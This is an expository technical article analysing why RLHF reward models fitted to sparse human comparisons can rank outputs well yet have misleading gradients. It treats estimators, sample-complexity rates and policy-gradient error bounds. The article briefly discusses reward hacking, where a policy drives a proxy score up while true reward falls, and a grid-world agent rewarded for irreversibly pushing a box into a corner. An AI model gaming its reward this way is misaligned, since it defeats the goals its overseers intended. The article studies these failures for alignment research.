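# How reliable are the gradients of reward models fitted to sparse human preferences?

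## What is a reward model, and which gradients does policy training take from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems towards goals that are hard to write down as rules. People look at pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use those choices to fit a reward model, a function that takes an output and returns a number meant to predict human preference. They then train a second system, the policy, to produce outputs with high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's use from control problems through summarisation and instruction following to ChatGPT, which made it widely known.

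A policy is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and samples one. Image generators and robot controllers are also policies, whose outputs are pictures and motor commands. Training changes the policy's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that should raise the scores the reward model gives its outputs. That direction depends on the differences between scores, and in some methods on the slope of the score as the output changes. A reward model can predict human choices well and still get the differences or the slope wrong.

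### From one choice to a score

Take a single comparison. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the question of why the sky is blue, and a person picks A. The usual assumption about such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, turns this into

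P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. As Lambert points out, only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small linear layer on top, which converts the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters, θ, to make the observed choices as likely as possible. That is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

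L(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(chosen) − r_θ(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose that before fitting, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.5. The person's actual choice then has a predicted probability of 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference is σ(r_A − r_B) − 1, here −0.57, so a fitting step pushes A up and B down. By the time A leads by 2, the loss has fallen to 0.13 and the size of the push to 0.12. This comparison puts no direct constraint on a third answer, C. Its score comes out of the network's architecture, its starting parameters and whatever other comparisons are in the data.

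For robots and games, people compare short clips of behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe the standard method, which sums the rewards over every step of each clip, applies the logistic function to the difference between the two sums, and minimises the same loss, counting a tie as half a preference for each clip. They argue that people may instead judge clips by how good the decisions were, regardless of total reward, and a preference model based on this idea better predicted their human subjects' choices. Under both accounts, a single choice is the only evidence about all the steps in two clips.

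### Sparse data and reward hacking

Preference data can be sparse because there are few labels, or because the labels, however many, cover only a few of the directions in which outputs can vary. Engineers typically draw both answers in a pair from the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure. If that policy writes polite three-paragraph answers, a hundred thousand comparisons may provide a lot of information about tone but very little about how to score a thirty-paragraph answer. Similarly, an image can vary in every pixel, but a comparison constrains only the difference between two images' scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have a gradient that points the wrong way.

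A reward model is fitted to approximate the true reward, the unknown function that human preferences supposedly reflect. A typical failure of training on this approximation is reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Ono and colleagues describe the problem as especially acute when preference data is limited, and say it worsens when the policy drifts away from the outputs that the data covered.

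Researchers can't observe the true reward, so to count a reward model's errors they substitute the scores of a stronger reward model, called the gold reward model. They use these scores, instead of human judgments, to label comparisons. They then fit a weaker reward model to those labels, train a policy on the weaker model, and check the results against the gold scores. This method can't detect errors that the two reward models share.

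### Three derivatives

Papers on reward models use the word "gradient" for three different quantities.

| Derivative | What changes | What responds | Where it comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting gradient | the reward model's parameters θ | the score of a given output | fitting the reward model to comparisons |
| Input gradient | the output y | the score of that output | training methods that differentiate through the reward model |
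| Policy gradient | the policy's parameters φ | the average score of the policy's outputs | every step of policy training |

We can picture the scores as a landscape, where each possible output is a point on the map and its score is the height there. The fitting gradient describes how the heights change as the reward model's parameters change. The input gradient is the slope at one point after fitting. The policy spreads probability over the map, and the policy gradient describes how to shift that probability to raise the average height.

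Claims about one of these gradients often rest on arguments about another. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise the size of the policy gradient, but their theoretical argument for this uses the input gradient. They acknowledge that the argument assumes continuous outputs with a distance between them, which is hard to define for text.

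The quantity that policy training raises usually has two parts:

J(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is an output sampled from the policy π_φ, and E is an average over both. The second part is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the one that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of log π_φ(y) − log π_ref(y) over the policy's own outputs, so a reply that is e times as likely under π_φ as under π_ref receives a penalty of β. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the policy among outputs where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty has become less common, and Lambert reports that many projects training models to reason omit it. Those projects mostly use rule-based rewards,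 but Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty with a learned reward model invites reward hacking.

### The score-function estimator

The policy gradient has an awkward feature: φ does not appear in the reward model at all. It appears only in the probabilities of the outputs. Leaving the penalty aside and taking one prompt, the average reward is the sum of π_φ(y) r(y) over all possible outputs, and its gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇π_φ(y). Since ∇π_φ = π_φ ∇log π_φ, that sum is again an average over the policy's own outputs:

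∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π_φ(y)].

So training can sample some outputs, score each one, find for each the direction in parameter space that makes it more likely, and add up those directions with the scores as weights. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. (The "score" in its name is the statistician's term for ∇log π and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.)

The policy gradient calculation uses one number from the reward model for each output and never differentiates the model. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) stress in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* that this makes the method very general: the function being maximised can be a simulator or any other black box, and the outputs can be discrete. But the estimator is noisy, because it uses only the value at each sampled point and, in the words of Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026)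 in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, "ignores all local geometry".

Raw scores also make poor weights. If every reply scores about 10, every sampled reply gets a strong upward push, and the useful signal is in the small differences between pushes. Subtracting a constant from all the scores removes most of the shared push and leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because probabilities sum to one for every φ and so E[∇log π_φ(y)] is zero. If the constant is the policy's average reward for the prompt, the weight becomes the advantage, which is how much better the reply scored than the policy's average for that prompt.

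In practice the average comes from a few samples. Here are four responses to one prompt, first with their original scores and then with 10 added to each.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Score + 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 12.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 11.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 8.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | | 10.5 | |

The update makes responses 1 and 2 more likely and response 4 less likely. Response 3 has a positive score but contributes nothing to the update because its score equals the mean. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the update, which is useful because comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine that constant. An error shared equally by all four responses therefore has no effect, but an error in one response shifts the mean and so also changes how the update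 treats the other three.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others, which for a group of four multiplies every advantage by 4/3. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides each score's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, giving about +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57 here. The advantages then depend on neither the scale of the rewards nor their average level. Neither method changes the sign of an advantage, which determines whether a response's own term in the update raises or lowers its probability. Both methods apply one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains an extra network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

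### The pathwise estimator

Some policies produce an output as a smooth function of their parameters and some independent noise, y = g_φ(ε). One can then hold the noise fixed, work out how a nudge to φ moves the output, and multiply by how that movement changes the score:

∇J = E[(∂y/∂φ)ᵀ ∇_y r(y)].

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, works backward in one pass from the score through the reward model to the output, and from there into the policy. The factor ∇_y r(y) is the input gradient, so every update depends directly on the slope of the reward model.

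Asadulaev and colleagues restate a known result that the two estimators agree on average when the policy adds noise to a central output and the reward is differentiable. The pathwise estimator typically has less variance when the reward is well behaved. In a made-up example, the reward on a single number is r(y) = y + 0.1 sin(100y). The ripple from the sine term never changes a score by more than 0.1, and a realistic set of comparisons would hardly reveal it. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(100y), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative over about 47% of the line. The ripple therefore changes a score-function weight by at most 0.1, but it can reverse a pathwise update from a single sample and make it nine times too large. If the policy's noise is wide compared with the ripple, averaging over enough samples brings the pathwise estimate back to 1. If the noise is narrower than the ripple,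 both estimators converge to the misleading local slope however many samples are averaged.

### Which fields use which

Policy training for language models relies almost entirely on the score-function estimator. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, so the reward can't be differentiated through the sampling step back to the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) names PPO, RLOO and GRPO as the typical choices, and all three take only scores from the reward model. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that backpropagation through a transformer's attention layers nevertheless carries an approximate pathwise signal from later tokens to earlier ones. Even if they are right, that signal passes through the policy's network, and the advantages enter as fixed numbers.

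*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, October 2026) reports an exception. It uses a small language model that refines continuous vectors over many steps and turns them into words only at the end. Han, Hu and Liu trained a critic, a network that predicts eventual success from a half-finished output, and backpropagated through it. Accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle Game24 rose from 44.0% to 58.2%, compared with 47.4% for a score-function version of the same training. This shows that the pathwise method can work on text in some cases. However, the reward came from a program that checked answers, so the result does not bear on gradients learned from human comparisons.

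Image generators can be trained with both kinds of gradient. Most current ones start from random noise and remove it step by step, and Han and colleagues list methods that treat each step as an action and apply score-function updates. Because the image is continuous and the reward model is a differentiable network, engineers can also backpropagate from the reward through the pixels into the generator. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), covers both methods for video, under the headings of denoising diffusion policy optimization and direct reward gradient.

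In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques, preference-based training began with score-function methods. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that early work on simulated robots used Trust Region Policy Optimization. Pathwise methods usually differentiate a critic, which estimates an action's total future reward, because the action affects later rewards through physics that the training program often cannot differentiate. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that a learned critic gives biased gradient estimates. When the rewards come from a reward model, the policy follows the gradient of a critic that is fitted to the outputs of another learned approximation.

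## Why can a reward model match the preference data and still have the wrong slope?

Suppose that an output is a single number x between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is x itself, so more is always better. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons comes out as

r(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x).

This is a milder version of the ripple that disrupted the pathwise estimator in the previous section. The model's score is always within 0.02 of the true score. The errors for two outputs therefore add up to at most 0.04, so the model correctly ranks every pair whose true scores differ by more than that. At least 92% of random pairs do, because (1 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.92. The model also ranks most of the closer pairs correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 98%.

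The slope of the fitted model is 1 + 2 cos(100x), which swings between −1 and 3, while the true slope is 1 everywhere. The model's slope is negative, and so has the wrong sign, wherever cos(100x) is below −½, which is about a third of all points. The ripple also creates sixteen local maxima between 0 and 1. An optimiser that starts at x = 0.3 and follows the slope uphill in small steps stops at x = 0.335, although the true reward keeps rising until x = 1.

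More comparisons would eventually reveal the ripple, but it would take many because the ripple changes the predicted probability of any choice by at most one percentage point. If people chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the true reward, it would take roughly 60,000 random comparisons to favour the straight line over the rippled one by odds of twenty to one, even for someone who already suspected this particular ripple. A ripple with a hundredth of the height and a hundred times the frequency has the same range of slopes, but would take 10,000 times as many comparisons to detect. The value error depends on the ripple's height, while the slope error depends on height times frequency, so a small value error does not by itself limit the slope error.

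Fitting a reward model is curve fitting, and curves with different slopes can pass through the same points. When an engineer hangs weights from a spring and plots its length against the weight, both a straight line and a wavy curve can fit her measurements. She can trust the line's slope because she knows from Hooke's law that, within limits, the extension is proportional to the force. We know of no similar law for human preferences, so the shape of a reward model between and beyond its comparisons has to come from assumptions about what kind of function the true reward is.

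### What comparisons identify

A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so it leaves much of the reward model unconstrained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference from such data "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". It recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on new pairs, their calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and the behaviour they lead to. The rippled model would do well on accuracy and calibration.

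Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant. This constant cancels out of the advantages and doesn't affect the input gradient. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) remove it by convention in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, requiring the scores for each prompt to sum to zero.

A constant added to the reward at every step does matter for robots and games whose episodes vary in length. Frye and Feige's *PARENTING* (2019) gives an example in a small grid world, where a reward model gives an agent +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. The quick route takes five steps, pushes the box into the corner and earns a total of 0. The safe route takes seven steps and earns +1. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step doesn't change how well the model fits comparisons between clips of equal length,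 but the totals become −5 and −6, so the agent does better by pushing the box. In practice, Knox and colleagues found that reward models fitted in the standard way performed catastrophically on grid worlds with variable episode lengths until the researchers corrected for the shift.

The scale of the reward is identifiable only if people are inconsistent. If judges prefer A to B 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap between them at 2. If they always prefer A, the data show that A is better but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows formally that noiseless choices between stretches of behaviour reveal only the order of their rewards, whereas noisy choices also reveal the rewards' relative sizes. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one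 that earns either a prize or −10 with equal chance. Noiseless comparisons of outcomes rank the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

With real preference data, nobody observes the 88% directly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each answer would take on the order of N log N. They contrast this sparse data with a public chatbot leaderboard, which ranks 130 systems using more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model has to infer how often people would agree about one pair from single votes on other pairs that it represents as similar. A network flexible enough to rank all its training pairs correctly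 can always lower its loss further by doubling every score, so the final scale of the scores depends on when the engineers stop training and on any penalty they add.

Putting answers in the right order is enough if a reward model's job is to pick the best of several finished answers, but not if it is used for policy training. Sun and colleagues argue that correct order is all a reward model needs, which would make errors in its slope matter little. But stretching the scores with an increasing function keeps the order and the direction of the input gradient at each point while changing the gradient's length, so some outputs get much larger updates than others. The advantages can also change sign. Suppose three answers score 0, 2 and 3. The mean is 1.67, so the middle answer has an advantage of +0.33. Scores of 0, 2 and 9 put the answers in the same order, but the mean is 3.67 and the middle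 answer has an advantage of −1.67, so its own term in the update makes it less likely instead of more likely.

### Slopes that point away from the data

Rescaling a reward model preserves the direction of its slope, but the model can vary much more freely in directions along which the compared outputs never differ. Suppose h is any function that is zero at every output in the data. Adding h to the reward model changes none of the scores used in the fit, so the loss stays the same, but h can have any slope at those outputs. For example, if outputs have two coordinates and every output in the data has y₂ = 0, then r = y₁ and r = y₁ − 50y₂ agree on all the data. An optimiser following the gradient of the second function decreases y₂ fifty times as fast as it increases y₁.

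*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a general version of this for classifiers. It assumes that realistic data lie on a thin, possibly curved surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space. Photographs are an example, since almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static. The paper shows that any smooth function on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen slopes at right angles to the surface. Two models can therefore give identical outputs on all realistic inputs, including any test set, while their gradients there look completely different. If the surface has d dimensions and the space has D, a model's gradient can match any target gradient with a mean squared error of at most d/D per coordinate, after rescaling. For a picture made of 150,000 numbers and a surface of 100 dimensions, that error is below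 0.001.

Their simplest case is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add a thousand times that quantity to the formula without changing anyone's score. This changes the gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender seem hardly to matter.

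Anders and colleagues then did the same with image classifiers, training a second network to copy the outputs of the first while making its gradient look like a picture of the number 42. On images that neither network had seen in training, the second network's gradient maps closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two networks' accuracy differed by about 0.2 percent.

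These gradients were wrong because they were deliberately manipulated, and nothing in ordinary training would push a gradient map toward showing a 42. The experiment therefore shows how little the data constrain the gradient, but it doesn't measure how bad gradients usually are. Some evidence on that comes from the original, unmanipulated networks, whose gradient maps also became considerably less noisy when Anders and colleagues removed the component at right angles to the surface. They attribute the noise to directions that training leaves essentially random.

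The work concerned classifiers, but its mathematics applies to functions in general, including reward models. Comparisons are a weaker constraint than the one in the theorem, because the added function h only has to take the same value at both outputs in each pair, rather than be zero on the data. Two models that agree everywhere on the surface must also have the same slopes along it, but a finite set of comparisons can't guarantee such agreement. The sine ripple is an error along the surface, in the gaps between the data.

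### How much data a slope needs

Suppose now that the outputs do cover their space, with no direction missing. The slope is still harder to learn than the value, and there is an exact result on how much harder. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considers an unknown function of d variables that has p derivatives, and asks how well any method could estimate it from n noisy labels. For the m-th derivative, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

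n^(−(p − m)/(2p + d)).

Setting m = 0 gives the rate for the function's value, and m = 1 gives the rate for its slope. With two derivatives and ten dimensions, the exponent is 1/7 for the value and 1/14 for the slope. Halving the value error therefore takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data, and halving the slope error takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as much.

| Dimensions (d) | Derivatives (p) | Data needed to halve the value error | Data needed to halve the slope error |
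|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 2 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 10 | 10 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁵ times | 2 × 10³¹ times |

In the third row, where the function is very smooth, estimating the slope takes hardly more labels than estimating the value. These are worst-case rates over every function with the given smoothness, so a method that correctly assumes the form of the reward can do far better. The rates also assume that every label is about the function's value, so they don't apply if an engineer collects labels about slopes directly.

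The gap arises because a small enough bump in the true function can go undetected. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had already proved the same rate for the error at a single point, and his result covers yes-or-no labels. His proof compares the true function with a copy that has a small bump added. The bump has width w and height w^p, which is about the tallest it can be at that width if the function has p bounded derivatives. The number of labels that land on the bump is proportional to n·w^d, and each provides evidence proportional to the height squared, w^(2p). The total evidence is therefore proportional to n·w^(2p + d), which stays constant as n grows if w = n^(−1/(2p + d)). More data makes the undetectable bump narrower and shallower but never eliminates it. The slope of its sides is the height divided by the width, w^(p − 1), which shrinks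 more slowly than the height.

For a reward function with two derivatives in ten dimensions, a million labels can leave undetected a bump that is, up to constant factors, about 0.37 wide and 0.14 high, with sides of slope 0.37. With a single label, all three numbers would be 1, so going from one label to a million reduces the undetectable slope by less than two thirds.

Each of Stone's labels describes one point, whereas a comparison involves two. The bump argument still holds, because a comparison provides evidence about the bump only if one of its outputs lands there, and n comparisons contain only 2n outputs, so the evidence still doesn't build up. A model therefore can't learn slopes from comparisons at a faster rate than Stone's, and it is less clear whether it can match that rate.

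Existing theorems about reward networks cover their scores and choices. Luo and colleagues study deep networks fitted to comparisons, under Bradley-Terry and several similar models. They bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by always choosing the answer that the fitted model scores highest. Their theorems imply that the squared value error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p/(2p + d)). That exponent is half of Stone's, but this is only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that comparisons are worse than ordinary labels. The regret bound is tighter when preferences are clear. If the best answer usually wins by a wide margin, the bound is close to proportional to the squared value error, but without any such assumption they can bound the regret only by the cube root of that error. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted choice probabilities converge on the true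 ones, at a rate that depends on the number of features describing each answer. Neither set of results bounds the slope, and a model with bad slopes can still choose well. The rippled model, for example, has zero regret because it ranks x = 1 above every other output.

### When smoothness rescues the slope

A small value error does guarantee a small slope error if the error can't bend sharply. Write e(x) for the fitted reward minus the true reward. Suppose that e is never larger than ε in size and that its second derivative is never larger than M. If the slope of e at some point is s, then moving a distance h to either side changes e by about s·h, with a correction of at most Mh²/2 for the bending. Since e has to stay between −ε and ε at both x − h and x + h,

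|s| ≤ ε/h + Mh/2.

This holds for every h, and the best choice is h = √(2ε/M), which gives

|s| ≤ √(2εM).

This is the simplest case of the Landau-Kolmogorov inequality. In the sine example, ε is 0.02 and M is 0.02 × 100² = 200, so the bound is 2.83. The actual slope error reaches 2, which is within the bound but twice the true slope. If M were at most 10, the same value error would give a slope error of at most 0.63, or at most 0.89 near 0 and 1, where there is room to move in only one direction. Both are below the true slope of 1, so the fitted slope would have the right sign everywhere.

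The square root also explains Stone's numbers. For a function with two derivatives, halving the bound on the slope error requires cutting the value error to a quarter. Each halving of the value error takes 128 times as much data, so cutting it to a quarter takes 128 × 128, or 16,384, times as much.

Applying this to a reward model requires justifying a value of M. Many networks, including the ones in Luo and colleagues' theorems, use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, and no finite M exists at a kink. Engineers can penalise bending in the fitted model, but the error also includes any bending in the true reward, which nobody can inspect. A penalty that removes false ripples will also smooth out real sharp changes in reward, such as the point at which one wrong digit makes a dosage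 dangerous.

The other problem is that the value error has to be small at x − h and x + h, and in a space of many dimensions those points may be far from the data. If the true reward is y₁, the earlier reward model y₁ − 50y₂ has an error of −50y₂. This error is zero at every output in the data, but its slope in the y₂ direction is −50. Because the error is linear, it adds nothing to a smoothness penalty on second derivatives. The inequality doesn't apply because the error grows quickly as y₂ moves away from zero, and no comparison includes an output where y₂ is nonzero. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy on them usually won't reveal the error.

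The inequality therefore gives a reason to trust the slope in directions where outputs vary and the data points are close together compared with h. A policy that samples widely also averages over fluctuations in the reward model that are narrower than the spread of its samples, so they affect its updates less.

### Do pretrained features get round the problem?

Reward models start from a language model or an image model that has already learned from enormous amounts of other data, so they don't learn from scratch in a space of a hundred dimensions. If human preferences depend on a few features that this model already represents, such as accuracy, tone and length, the effective dimension is low and Stone's rates are less severe. With three features and a reward function that has two derivatives, halving the value error takes 11 times as much data and halving the slope error takes 128 times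 as much.

The analysis by Sun and colleagues rests on this idea. It treats each answer as a list of numbers from a known embedding, the internal representation of a pretrained model, and the reward as an unknown function of those numbers. But a large language model's embedding has thousands of dimensions, often 4,096, and if the reward can be any smooth function of them, the objection makes the problem worse. The objection works only if the reward is also a simple function of the features, ideally a weighted sum, which is what a linear layer on top of the model computes.

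Slopes are much easier to estimate if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose that the compared answers differ equally and independently in every feature, and that the reward is scaled so the typical score gap is 1. Standard theory for logistic regression then gives each weight an error of about 2.2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the fitted weights point about 24° away from the true ones, and a feature of average importance gets the wrong sign about 1% of the time. With 20,000 comparisons the angle is about 45°, though the formula underestimates the error when there are only a few times as many labels as weights. With ten features and the same 20,000 comparisons, the angle would be under 3°. In this linear case, halving the error in either values or slopes takes four times as much data.

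The weak assumption is that the compared answers vary equally in every feature. If they differ only a tenth as much in one feature as in the others, the error in its weight is ten times as large. A feature of average importance then gets the wrong sign about 41% of the time, even with 100,000 comparisons. If the answers don't differ in a feature at all, the data can't determine its weight. In a linear layer, that weight keeps its starting value, typically near zero, because gradient descent changes the weights only along differences that occur in the comparisons. If no answer in the data contains an insult, for example, an insult will barely change the model's score, even though people would object strongly. This gives some protection against random slopes, but less when engineers adjust the whole network during fitting, because the features themselves then change.

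Methods that differentiate through the reward model also depend on how its features change with the input. The input gradient is the gradient with respect to the features, multiplied by the rate at which each feature changes with the pixels or actions. If the embedding is fixed, preference data can only improve the first factor. Suppose the true reward is x and a pretrained feature equals x + 0.02 sin(100x). Even if the comparisons lead to the correct weight of exactly 1, the model's slope with respect to x is 1 + 2 cos(100x), which has the wrong sign at a third of all points. The result of Anders and colleagues applies to the embedding too, since its training data also lie on a thin surface.

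Score-function training on text never uses that second factor, so pretrained features help most there. It depends on correct score differences between the policy's own answers. A weighted sum of those features can supply them as long as the features that distinguish those answers also varied among the answers people compared.

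## How do errors in the reward become errors in the policy's update?

A policy-gradient step averages over the policy's own outputs, so many scoring errors cancel out, and an error does harm only if its effect remains after averaging.

Write e(y) = r_θ(y) − r*(y) for the reward model's error on output y, where r* is the true reward. Write s(y) for ∇log π_φ(y), the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Training follows E[r_θ(y) s(y)], while the correct update would follow E[r*(y) s(y)]. Subtracting the second from the first gives

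error in the policy gradient = E[e(y) s(y)] = Cov(e, s).

The two expressions are equal because s averages to zero over the policy's outputs. Any KL penalty appears in both updates and drops out.

Suppose a single parameter φ sets the probability p = σ(φ) that a language model writes a long answer instead of a short one. Then s is 1 − p for a long answer and −p for a short one, and the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average error between long and short answers. If long answers are truly worse by 0.1 and p is 0.5, the correct gradient is −0.025. A reward model that overrates long answers by an average of 0.2 relative to short ones adds an error of +0.05, so the gradient becomes +0.025 and training makes the answers longer. Much larger errors on individual answers would not change this gradient if they had the same average for long and short answers.

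### A bound on the error

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For a policy with one parameter, this means

|error in the policy gradient| ≤ SD(e) · √F.

Here SD(e) is the standard deviation of the reward error over the policy's outputs, and F = E[s²] is the Fisher information. With many parameters, F becomes the matrix E[s sᵀ], and the bound along a unit direction v becomes SD(e)√(vᵀFv). This general case follows from an identity in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026), which treats the policy gradient as a linear map from reward functions to directions in parameter space and shows that this map multiplied by its transpose equals F. The length of the whole error vector is therefore at most SD(e) times the square root of F's largest eigenvalue.

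The first factor depends only on errors in outputs that the policy produces. An error of 5 on an output that turns up once in a million samples contributes 0.005 to SD(e), and an error that is the same for every output contributes nothing.

The Fisher information F measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change with its parameters. A small parameter step δ changes the policy by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. Together with the bound, this implies that the error in the reward model's estimate of the gain from a small step is at most SD(e) · √(2·KL), which is 0.14 · SD(e) for a KL divergence of 0.01.

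A large Fisher information doesn't make an update less trustworthy, because it enlarges the correct gradient as well. *AWPO* (2025) rewrites the policy gradient in coordinates rescaled by F, which leaves the variance of the advantages and their correlation with s. Doing the same for the error and for the true reward, with one parameter, gives

error / correct gradient = [corr(e, s) · SD(e)] / [corr(r*, s) · SD(r*)].

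The direction of the update thus depends on how much the errors vary, relative to the true rewards, across the answers the policy currently writes. If those answers are all about equally good, the standard deviation of the true rewards, SD(r*), is small, and even slight errors can reverse the update.

The bound is often loose for any one parameter. If individual answers in the length example also had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the bound would rise to about 0.5 while the actual error stayed at 0.05. However, a large network has so many parameters that some combination of them is likely to correlate with almost any pattern of errors. In the extreme case of a policy with a separate parameter for every output, some combination always has a correlation of exactly 1 with the errors.

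### How the policy's spread smooths the reward

The rippled reward model from the previous section, x + 0.02 sin(100x), had a false slope of up to 2 on top of a true slope of 1. Suppose that a policy samples x from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation w, and that training adjusts μ. Averaging a sine wave of this frequency over the Gaussian multiplies its height by exp(−(100w)²/2). For w = 0.03 this factor is exp(−4.5), or 0.011, so the slope of the expected score is

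1 + 0.022 cos(100μ).

The false slope has shrunk from 2 to about 0.02.

The policy's spread protects both estimators of the policy gradient equally. For the error term, the score-function estimator averages e(x)(x − μ)/w², and the pathwise estimator averages the slope e′(x). Changing a Gaussian's mean shifts the curve without changing its shape, so ∂π/∂μ = −∂π/∂x. Integration by parts then turns ∫ e (∂π/∂μ) dx into ∫ e′ π dx, so the two averages are equal in expectation. The score-function estimator therefore gets no extra protection from never differentiating the reward model. The two estimators also have similar noise in this example. A single-sample estimate from either has a standard deviation of roughly 1.5, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 200 samples.

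As the policy narrows, the false slope returns. The table shows the worst position for μ at each width.

| Policy's standard deviation | False slope | Cauchy-Schwarz bound | Resulting gradient (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.32 | −0.21 |
| 0.003 | 1.91 | 1.91 | −0.91 |

The ripple can reverse the update when the policy's width is below about 0.012. The bound is far too loose for the widest policy but almost exact for the narrowest, because the narrowest policy's samples all lie on one side of a single ripple, where the error is nearly linear.

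If training also adjusts w, it can itself cause the narrowing, because a policy centred on a crest of the ripple scores higher by concentrating there. The expected score rises by 0.07 per unit decrease in w at w = 0.03 and by 1.2 at w = 0.01, so the pressure to narrow increases as the policy narrows and loses its protection from the ripple.

Smoothing also removes only errors that fluctuate within the policy's spread. The reward model y₁ − 50y₂ has an error that grows steadily in a direction the data never covered. Its false slope of −50 remains at any width, because averaging a straight line over a Gaussian doesn't change its slope. Text has no natural distance between answers, but sampling many answers has a similar effect. It tends to cancel errors specific to individual answers but not a general preference for long ones.

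### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Applied to the scores instead of their errors, the same inequality limits the gradient itself to SD(r_θ) · √F. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* builds a theory of training speed on this connection. Its central quantity is the reward variance,

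Var(r_θ) = E[(r_θ(y) − E[r_θ])²] = ½ E[(r_θ(y) − r_θ(y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy for the same prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, whereas reward variance measures how far apart it puts them.

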